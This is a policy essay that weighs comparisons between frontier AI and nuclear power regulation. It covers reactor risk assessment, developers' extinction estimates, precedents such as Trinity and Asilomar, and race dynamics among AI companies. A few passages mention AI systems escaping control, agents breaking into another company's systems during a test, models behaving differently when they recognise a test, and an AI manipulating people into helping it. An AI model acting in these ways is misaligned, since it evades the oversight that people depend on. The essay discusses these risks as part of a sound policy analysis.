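# The nuclear power comparison and the case for and against AI industry self-governance

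## The nuclear comparison and the argument built on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders and senior staff have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and have put the chance at ten per cent or more. The companies still compete to build it, and in the United States they do so largely under safety rules they wrote themselves. Critics often compare this arrangement with civilian nuclear power, where no company may run a plant until a government regulator has judged it safe.

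The comparison is usually a thought experiment. A laboratory developing nuclear power tells the public that its reactor has a ten per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but that it must carry on because rivals will build reactors anyway. It then asks the state to let it supervise itself. Most people would expect the state to refuse, and critics ask why an AI company should be treated differently.

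Real companies fit the first two parts of this story better than the third. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above ten per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said its staff continue because they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The report adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined more than 1,000 technology workers in July in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. A closer match for a company like his would be a laboratory that asks for a law and runs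 its reactor under its own rules until one is passed.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison has no single known author. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has used versions of it for years. He complained to Fortune (2023) about colleagues who treat talk of danger as hostility to science, and said it is "not anti-physics to say nuclear power plants could explode" if nobody takes enough care of them. He made the same point to the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), saying that a person who keeps reactors from exploding is only showing common sense, not scepticism of nuclear energy.

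By the end of 2025 he had turned the remark into an argument about standards. In a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he described how a state sets a maximum acceptable yearly chance of a meltdown and requires operators to show, through a mathematical analysis of components and backup systems, that their plant stays below it. He then compared that limit with the risk figures given by AI chief executives. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that by such a standard today's AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow"; on the podcast he put the factor at several million. His method of applying a limit that society already accepts for one hazard to another matters more than the difference between these figures.

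Russell also uses "Chernobyl" as a measure of how bad things must get before a state acts, rather than as a standard for what a company may do. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports his account of a private talk with the head of a leading AI company, who thought an accident of that size was the best realistic outcome because it would push governments to regulate.

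Others have also compared AI to nuclear power. Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI argued in October 2026 that companies should release frontier models only with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Axios used aviation instead, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

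The closest thing to the full thought experiment is a parody posted to an online forum in 2024, in which an imaginary power company announces its "responsible nuclear policy." At least one reader took the target to be Anthropic's safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The power company admits that it is not yet sure how to operate its plant safely. It defines a catastrophe as more than 10,000 deaths, and the author later explained that the company was therefore willing to accept any number below that while having no safety commitments in force.

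The parody misfired with that same reader, who replied that regulators already restrict nuclear power far too much. To him, the "balanced, pragmatic approach" to its dangers that the author had meant as a joke sounded like an improvement. He rewrote the announcement for a vaccine maker to show how reasonable it could seem. He thought the American drug and nuclear regulators work so hard to prevent deaths from approved products that they ignore the deaths that delay causes. The author withdrew the post as too confusing. The reader thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis was sufficient for AI precisely because the costs might include human extinction, so he was not defending the AI companies. He and the author both feared AI but disagreed about whether nuclear regulation was an example to follow or to avoid.

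### Power stations and weapons

AI is compared to nuclear weapons more often than to nuclear power stations, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. An article in War on the Rocks finds the weapons comparison everywhere in government rhetoric, from calls for a new Manhattan Project to proposals modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI describes superintelligence as a weapon that people would allow to control itself. David Krueger, a researcher who thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course, wants the world to treat superintelligence as cautiously as it treats nuclear arms, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Russell uses similar language when he speaks of an "arms race" and of chief executives who wish to "disarm".

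The comparison with nuclear power stations concerns accidents in a civilian industry, where the public worries that an operator will lose control of its own reactor. Nuclear weapons raise a different worry, that somebody will use them deliberately or that they will reach the wrong hands. AI may pose both dangers. Russell told AFP that he considers human misuse the greater risk over the next year or two, so an argument from reactor safety covers only part of what he fears.

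The reactor and weapons comparisons also lead to different remedies, because a private company may own a reactor if it obtains a licence and submits to inspection, but may not own a warhead on any terms. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder argues from the weapons comparison and suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. He cites an essay in which Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes or cars, which inspection and engineering standards keep manageable. Anyone who accepts that description has reason to think a reactor-style licence is too weak. Russell notes in Handelsblatt that states go to enormous lengths to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, while AI companies try to make their product available as fast and as widely as possible. Unlike a power company, which sells electricity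 but not access to its reactor, an AI company sells access to the hazardous technology itself.

### Forms of control

The dispute about who should control AI turns on a few terms that writers often use loosely.

*Self-governance* means safety rules that a company writes, applies and can change by itself. Anthropic's safety framework is an example. It included a pledge to halt development if the company could not control the risks of its models, but Anthropic removed the pledge in 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry.

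Under *industry self-regulation*, competing companies jointly set rules and inspect one another. American reactor operators have done this since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). If a government agency approves the industry's rules and can step in, this is called *supervised self-regulation*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight, works this way, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar body for AI.

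*State regulation* consists of binding rules made under law, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, with penalties that a public authority can impose. *Licensing*, its strictest common form, forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. A company must therefore make its case before it begins, whereas most laws let it proceed and leave the authority to find any breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American civilian reactors since 1975.

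None of these labels guarantees safety. Russell calls a rule effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and he doubts that the AI Act's drafters had a clear idea of how to do that.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the thought experiment can stand as an argument.

1. Frontier AI developers themselves estimate a large risk of catastrophe.
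2. No state would permit a reactor at such a risk, and AI deserves the same standard.
3. A race, in which being first pays so much that each developer gains by giving up some safety for speed, keeps developers from restraining themselves.
4. Only the state can supply the missing restraint, and it must do so by licensing.

The conclusion is that self-governance cannot substitute for state regulation.

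Premise 2 combines a fact about reactors with a judgement about AI, and a person can accept the fact but reject the judgement. Russell would go further than the premise. He thinks the limit for AI should be far stricter than the limit for a reactor, because extinction is much worse than a meltdown.

For premise 3 he relies partly on private conversations. He says in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) that he believes the chief executive of every major AI company wants to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would fire the chief executive. This evidence is secondhand and he mostly does not name his sources, but it agrees with the reason Anthropic gave publicly for dropping its pledge.

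The conclusion needs only one of premise 4's two claims, that the state alone can supply restraint. If that is true, self-governance cannot replace state action, whether the state uses licences, fines or some other instrument. The conclusion does not imply that self-governance is useless. Google wrote in 2023 that self-regulation is vital but "not enough", which is close to the conclusion. Much of the dispute between the companies and their critics is therefore about licensing and about what should happen before any law exists.

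The argument also has a gap between premises 3 and 4, because developers may be able to hold back together even if none can do so alone.

### Changing the story

Small changes to the laboratory's situation show how much each premise has to bear.

Premise 1 is weaker if the director of the laboratory admits that the ten per cent is a guess, and in the case of AI that admission would be honest. Russell calls the chief executives' figure "a seat of the pants guess". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", and Axios explains that inside a laboratory ten per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty. The director may also gain from a frightening number. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that talk of all-powerful models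 helps the sale.

Premise 1 is weaker because the estimate is a guess, but the laboratory should still have to show that its system is safe. A reactor operator has to prove to the NRC that its plant is safe, so it would not get a licence on the basis of a guess, however low the guessed risk. Russell applies the same standard to AI. He wants the state to tell companies "prove to us" that the risk is below a set limit, and he describes their answer as an admission that they do not know how. This version of the argument requires only that nobody has shown the risk to be small and that there is some reason to think a catastrophe is possible, so it does not depend on the developers' estimates being right. GZERO Media disputes that there is such a reason in the case of extinction, calling the scenarios vague, but still wants regulation because of cyberattacks and other harms short of extinction.

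In the next version of the comparison, the reactor is still being designed and the laboratory's present machines are fairly harmless. Russell told AFP that existential fears do not concern current AI systems, and in Axios's example Boeing was also talking about its next aircraft. A regulator can assess an unbuilt plant by examining its design, but a future AI system has no comparable design to examine. Russell says developers do not understand how even their present systems work, so premise 2 would need a kind of standard that reactor regulators have never had to write.

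The judgement in premise 2 is harder to defend if the reactor promises far more than electricity. A state that turns down an ordinary plant loses little, because it can burn gas or build wind farms instead. If the plant would also cure diseases and multiply the country's wealth, turning it down would mean that people die who could have been saved. The interviewer in Merion West makes this case against Krueger, arguing that society stands to gain a great deal from AI and that heavy regulation tends to stifle innovation and favour the companies with the best political connections. The forum reply about vaccines relies on the same idea.

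Daalder offers new drugs as a counterexample. They save lives too, but states still require their makers to complete years of controlled trials, whatever the pressure from a competitor. Russell adds that many of the promised benefits do not require general AI, and cites the specialised protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. Someone must also judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and a company that would keep much of the profit and bear little of the damage is badly placed to do that for everyone else. Vast benefits are therefore a much stronger reason to relax the reactor standard than to leave the decision with the company.

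A rival laboratory abroad poses a different problem. Premise 3 still holds, since the race only moves from companies to countries, but premise 4 is weaker because a licence binds only those within the licensing state's reach. This objection matters greatly in practice. GZERO Media reports that President Trump immediately rejected Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace AI development because it might give up the American lead to China. Reactors offer little guidance here, because a foreign meltdown does most of its damage near the plant. A country therefore gets most of the benefit by holding its own plants to a high standard. But if an AI system anywhere could kill people everywhere, a national licence removes only the share of the risk that arises at home.

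The size of the remaining share would depend on what the rival does. Russell told Whitworth that China is not unregulated, and that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, must submit their systems to rigorous government testing. If he is right, the foreign rival is a weaker excuse than it seems, though the Chinese government's tests may not address the dangers that worry him.

The last version has the operators inspect one another. It directly addresses the gap between premises 3 and 4, and it has the advantage of having been tried in the nuclear industry. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear power to Russell's. He separates two tasks of regulation, learning about new risks and punishing those who break binding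 rules, and credits INPO with doing the first well because the industry supplied the best experts. He wants the large American AI companies to found a similar body. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, sees a motive for them to join, since one company's recklessness could cause an accident that ruins them all.

Neither Bhardwaj nor Victor thinks that mutual inspection works on its own. Bhardwaj writes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that private coordination succeeds only inside a wider system of "transparency, verification and public authority", and that without one it amounts to taking companies at their word. American reactor operators, for example, had to satisfy the NRC as well as their peers. Victor observes that industries police themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise impose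 something worse. He suspects that the American government can no longer make that threat credible, and he warns that a single large company could wreck the scheme by refusing to join.

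## How much risk a reactor may pose and how much AI developers estimate

The argument's first two premises compare a figure from AI developers with a standard for reactors. Engineers calculate the reactor figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements. The ratio between them means little unless we know what each number measures.

### How engineers calculate a reactor's risk

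Analysts estimate a reactor's risk with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They begin with a list of events that could disturb the plant, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and take the frequency of each from operating records. For each event they draw an event tree, whose branches show which safety systems then work and which fail. To find the chance that a system fails, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The failure rates of the parts come from tests and maintenance records. Multiplying the event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the yearly frequency of one accident sequence. Analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences in which the fuel overheats and is damaged. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year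 of such an accident at that reactor.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. But a single flood or maintenance mistake can also disable both, and suppose this adds another one in 1,000. If operators then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, the whole sequence has about a 5 in a million chance of happening each year. The shared cause accounts for more than two thirds of that. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences, then estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how many people would die.

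According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, no method for calculating the overall safety of an ordinary reactor existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before then, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, licensed reactors using pessimistic assumptions. It assumed certain severe accidents would happen, put an upper bound on the harm they could do to the public, and required several layers of protection in case one failed. It then judged whether a plant posed "no undue risk", without quantifying the remaining risk.

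### The NRC's safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry told the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 the NRC set two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from all other causes. An American's yearly risk of accidental death is roughly 5 in 10,000, so the accident goal allows about 5 in 10 million. The NRC reasoned that at this level people nearby would have no special reason to worry about the plant.

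Calculating deaths among people living near a reactor is laborious, so the NRC's staff mostly use two simpler figures: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for core damage, and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release. In a large early release, so much radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate that it could cause immediate injury or death. The 1986 policy also proposed a figure of 1 in a million per reactor-year for any large release. The staff never found a practical definition of "large" and gave up in 1993, after concluding that the figure was far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

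None of these numbers is a legal limit. In 1990, the NRC's commissioners decided that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They use the goals to judge whether the agency's rules as a whole are strict enough. An individual plant gets its licence by complying with those rules. If a plant's core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000, the staff expect its operator to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged. In 1987, the agency's advisory committee had warned of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". The committee also wanted a goal for how well a plant is run. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety but could not see how to quantify it.

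Russell's account, in which operators prove that they stay below a set limit, therefore fits American practice only loosely. Premise 2 does not depend on that account, because no reading of "no undue risk" would allow a reactor that its own designers thought had a one in ten chance of killing people living nearby.

### What people in AI companies have estimated

The AI risk estimates come from interviews, social media posts and private conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted in September 2026. Whitworth lists figures for three chief executives but doesn't say where they gave them. Handelsblatt gives one for Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, and AI Impacts' late 2023 essay *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gives one for the former OpenAI researcher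 Paul Christiano. The highest figures are also the hardest to check, because they come from unnamed engineers at leading companies. Mint (2026) reports that Russell told a meeting in New Delhi what the engineers had said to him.

| Who | Estimate | Harm | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September 2026) | more than 10% | human extinction | next ten years | Los Angeles Times |
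| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (by December 2025) | 25% | catastrophic harm to humanity | none given | Whitworth |
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024) | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | none given | Whitworth |
| Sundar Pichai, Google (by December 2025) | 10% | catastrophic harm to humanity | none given | Whitworth |
| Emmett Shear, formerly OpenAI (by January 2026) | 5 to 50% | human extinction | none given | Handelsblatt |
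| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI (by 2023) | 10 to 20% | human extinction | none given | AI Impacts |
| Unnamed engineers (by February 2026) | 60 to 70% | human extinction | none given | Mint |

Only Hubinger's estimate comes with a time span, which is needed to convert a probability into a yearly rate. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article misstates that span as "this decade", but the article itself has "within the next decade", a difference of about six years.

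Some of the figures also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes Russell's summary of the chief executives' view that there is a "10, 20, 25, even 50% chance" of extinction *if* they succeed in building AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. In January 2026 Russell told Handelsblatt that he saw about a 25 per cent chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before the investment bubble bursts. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2.5 to 12.5 per cent from the current boom. Russell expects such systems to arrive eventually even if the bubble bursts, so a crash would postpone the remaining risk rather than remove it.

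Surveys of researchers give somewhat lower numbers. AI Impacts reported a median of 5 to 10 per cent for outcomes such as extinction in a 2022 survey, depending on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers and again found medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The median was 5 per cent when the question was about extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years. Both surveys predate the systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now. Opinion also varied widely. AI Impacts cites two self-described optimists who put a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a powerful AI built with current methods was almost certain to kill everybody.

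### Working the comparison

The bottom of Hubinger's range is 10 per cent over ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1.05 per cent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). This is about 105 times the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000, and about 1,050 times the figure for a large early release.

The multiple depends on the time span. If the same 10 per cent risk covered only the four years to 2030, the yearly risk would be 2.6 per cent and the multiple 260. The survey's 5 per cent over a century is about 0.05 per cent a year, or five times the core damage figure. The optimists' 1 per cent over a century is almost exactly equal to the core damage figure.

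The two figures also differ in scope, since the core damage figure applies to one reactor and Hubinger's estimate covers an entire technology. If each of the roughly 94 reactors in the United States just met the core damage figure, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be nearly 1 per cent a year and about 9 per cent over ten years, which is close to Hubinger's estimate for AI. That similarity alone does not show that Americans already live with a nuclear risk as large as the one that alarms people about AI.

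But core damage rarely kills anyone. The accident at Three Mile Island melted a large part of the reactor's core and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everybody dies. The figure of 105 therefore compares the loss of a reactor with human extinction. The fleet calculation corrects for the number of reactors but not for this difference in severity.

The 1986 health goals are a better match because they limit the risk of death. Extinction would kill everyone, so on Hubinger's estimate each person faces a yearly risk of death of at least 1.05 per cent. The accident goal limits the yearly risk to a reactor's closest neighbours to about 5 in 10 million. The AI risk would be about 21,000 times that limit, and about 20 times a typical American's yearly risk of dying in any kind of accident. It would also fall on eight billion people, most of whom have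 no say in the matter, while the goal covers people living within a mile of a plant.

This version of the comparison holds even if the estimate is much too high. If Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 20 times the goal. The optimists' 1 per cent, spread over a century, is 200 times the goal. Meeting the goal would require the chance of extinction over ten years to be about 1 in 200,000 or lower, and nobody in the table gives an estimate close to that.

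### Russell's multiples

Russell has published much larger ratios, which do not agree with one another. In *Germansplaining*, Koch reports what Russell told a conference in Munich in January 2026. The table compares that account with two others and recalculates the ratios, first with the AI risk as quoted and then with a 10 per cent risk spread over ten years.

| Reported by | Yearly limit | AI risk quoted | Russell's factor | Recalculated | With 10% over ten years |
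|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth | extinction, 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10 to 25% | 100,000 to 1 million | 10 million to 250 million | 1 million to 10 million |
| Koch | extinction, 1 in 100 million | about 10% | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Mint | reactor failure, 1 in 10 million | 10 to 20%, and 60 to 70% | 10 million to 50 million | 1 million to 7 million | 100,000 |

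The factor in Mint cannot follow from the figures printed with it, because even a 100 per cent chance of extinction would be only 10 million times the limit of 1 in 10 million. The most likely explanation is that Russell was using his stricter limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million. Dividing the range he usually attributes to the chief executives, 10 to 50 per cent, by that limit gives exactly 10 million to 50 million.

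Koch's figures produce the published factor only if a total risk is divided by a yearly limit. Spreading the 10 per cent risk over a decade reduces the factor to a million. Whitworth's published factor is lower than the figures around it imply. One way to reach 100,000 is to spread a 10 per cent risk over a century.

Russell's benchmark for reactors varies too. In Munich he put the accepted yearly chance of a meltdown at one in a million, and in the other two accounts at one in 10 million. Both are far stricter than the NRC's figure for core damage. He then makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. That factor reflects a judgement about how much worse extinction is, and it is small if the two are compared by number of deaths. In Handelsblatt he said that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero". No activity could meet that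 limit, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as the mathematician Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo did so in 1914.

Russell's multiples are therefore best treated as illustrations, but the request behind them is more useful. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Nuclear engineers have thought this way since at least 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the British atomic energy authority proposed judging an accident by both its frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Similar limits for AI would have to cover the frequency of crippling cyberattacks as well as the chance of extinction, and would stop people from dividing figures for one harm by limits for another.

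### Opinions and measurements

Critics of the AI figures object to the talk of extinction as well as the guesswork behind the numbers. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) argues that such talk distorts the calculation, because almost any measure looks acceptable if it might prevent everyone's death, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

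Defenders of the comparison reply that a reactor whose risk nobody could calculate would not get a licence. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell had already urged a US Senate forum to put the burden of proof on developers. Häggström wants the same because no reliable probabilities exist for a new AI model.

The reply is historically inaccurate, since the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years without a calculated estimate of their risk. But its engineers knew the physics of the reactors, could list the main ways they might fail, and could put an upper bound on the harm. It would be more accurate to reply that a reactor gets no licence if its designers cannot explain how it might fail and what would contain the failure. AI developers are in a weaker position than the reactor designers of the 1960s if, as Russell says, they do not understand their own systems.

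An event tree for AI would be hard to complete. The first event would be an AI system escaping its developer's control, and there are already operating data for that. In July 2026, some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The later branches would cover whether people notice in time, whether the system can keep itself running elsewhere, and whether it can do harm in the physical world. Nobody has a failure rate for the last branch. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times expect even a very strong AI to need humans to build and operate things for it, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop, but Häggström thinks it could persuade or manipulate people into helping.

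Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards may also underestimate the risk, because a shared cause can make several fail together. In the diesel generator example, a shared cause contributed most of the risk. An AI system that was trying to get round its safeguards would be a shared cause of failure for all of them. This includes the tests, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which a diesel generator cannot do. A low estimate obtained by multiplication would therefore deserve less trust for AI than for a reactor.

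### The question of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have calculated the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe before. In 1942, some of the physicists who would later build the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They could not settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would have killed everyone. But they knew they had to calculate whether the reactions would release energy faster than the air could lose it. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others did so and found that the reactions would not. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

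Häggström quotes the last sentence of the report by Konopinski and colleagues, which calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He takes this as a sign that those in charge went ahead without being sure. But the report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it does not show exactly what they had been told beforehand.

The limit for acceptable risk that people often take from this episode, 3 in a million, has a doubtful origin. The only source is the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading scientists. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about 3 in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe denied in 1976 that there had been any such probability, saying that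 igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, because he lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it. His silence is weak evidence, and it would be an odd coincidence if the calculated risk had fallen just below the limit he chose.

If the figure is genuine, Compton's limit was a 3 in a million chance of ending humanity, which amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths with the world population of 1945. A 10 per cent chance is about 33,000 times that limit. Compton set it even though he took the project seriously and, as Buck remembered him, saw the alternative as slavery under the Nazis, which he thought was better than risking the end of humanity.

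The Homeland Security News Wire article uses the bomb to argue for discipline in claims about AI, and praises the physicists for investigating "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". The example also supports critics of AI companies, because the people who wanted to build the bomb did the investigating themselves, before the test. AI developers have no comparable result. AI Impacts notes that their field has no agreed method for calculating extinction risk and no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics.

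In 1999, reports that a new particle collider in New York might destroy the planet led physicists to publish safety assessments. One group, writing for the European laboratory CERN, put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million and called this a "safe and stringent" bound. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that a risk of that size would still mean an expected 120 deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of 1 in a quadrillion per year. He also argued that society should agree on such limits well in advance and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate, two conditions that AI companies' estimates of their own risk do not meet.

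Biologists in the 1970s faced a danger they could not calculate, as AI developers do now. Some feared that combining the DNA of different organisms might create a deadly germ, and in 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked colleagues to halt certain experiments. Their colleagues complied until scientists at a conference the following year agreed on guidelines, which the government then made a condition of research funding. Berg said decades later that they had overestimated the risk but "had no data as a basis for deciding". The pause is an encouraging precedent because it was short and required little sacrifice, though the biologists, unlike AI developers, were not running companies with investors to repay.

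### Whether large benefits justify the risk

Even if the estimates are roughly right, the risk might be worth taking if the benefits were large enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions. He calls this figure his "Faust parameter" and argues that AI might also save people from other threats to their survival. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

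Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out the trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, which is almost exactly Hubinger's figure expressed per year. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep what it has gained. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

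growth rate ÷ extinction risk > value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for people today. The left side is 10, so society should start. It should stop when people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption, because by then they have too much to lose.

How long society should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should stop after 40 years, when people would be 55 times richer and the cumulative chance of extinction would be one in three. Economists often assume that the benefit shrinks faster. Under one common assumption of this kind, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent. Under a stronger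 version, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2 per cent.

The same rule gives a cut-off above which society should never start. With 10 per cent growth and a value of 6, the cut-off is a yearly risk of 1.67 per cent, or about 15 per cent over ten years. Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent is below it, but Amodei's 25 per cent, read as a ten-year figure, is 2.8 per cent a year, well above it. If AI raised growth to only 5 per cent a year, the cut-off would drop to 0.83 per cent and even Hubinger's minimum would be too high.

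People might accept more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth, because extra years of life do not lose their appeal as extra possessions do. Jones finds that if AI halved death rates, even fairly cautious people might accept a one-off extinction risk of around 25%. A person can therefore believe the developers' estimates, reason carefully and still want to go ahead, so the judgement in premise 2 is open to serious dispute. But the result rests on benefits that are as speculative as the risk. It also assumes that society can stop whenever it chooses, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

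Jones's calculation is made on behalf of society as a whole, but its members have not been asked whether they agree. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, and notes that the driver at least asks his passengers. He concedes that giving every person on Earth a veto would end most large engineering projects. He wants a democratic decision instead, with AI risk at the centre of an election campaign and voters who understand it.

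Nuclear regulators take a plant's benefits into account, but only at certain points. When the NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, it compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant with the same output. In later practice, the NRC weighs costs when it considers safety improvements beyond what it calls adequate protection, but an operator cannot use the value of its electricity to justify providing less than that. A state could treat AI the same way, using reasoning like Jones's to set the minimum level of protection and then holding every developer to it.

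## Why a developer that sees the danger may still race

Jones's calculation assumed that society could stop using AI once the risk outweighed the gain. Premise 3 of the argument is that competing companies will not stop by themselves, because each gains by giving up some safety for speed. This can be true even of companies that fully understand the danger, but only under certain conditions, which determine what would make them stop.

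### Two companies and two games

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100, and each can either race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also risks a disaster that would wipe out both companies. The chance is 10 per cent if one races, 20 per cent if both do and zero if neither does. A company that races alone can expect 80 × 0.9 = 72. The table gives the expected profits, with A's first.

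| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

A expects 22 more from racing than from holding back, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used for the companies' position.

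Now suppose the technology is more dangerous, so that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if one company races and 60 per cent if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. Each company would therefore hold back if it were sure the other would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

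The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it believed B's promise to hold back, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a fine of more than 22 on any company that races. In the stag hunt, A will hold back without a fine if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so an inspector who can confirm that B has stopped may be enough.

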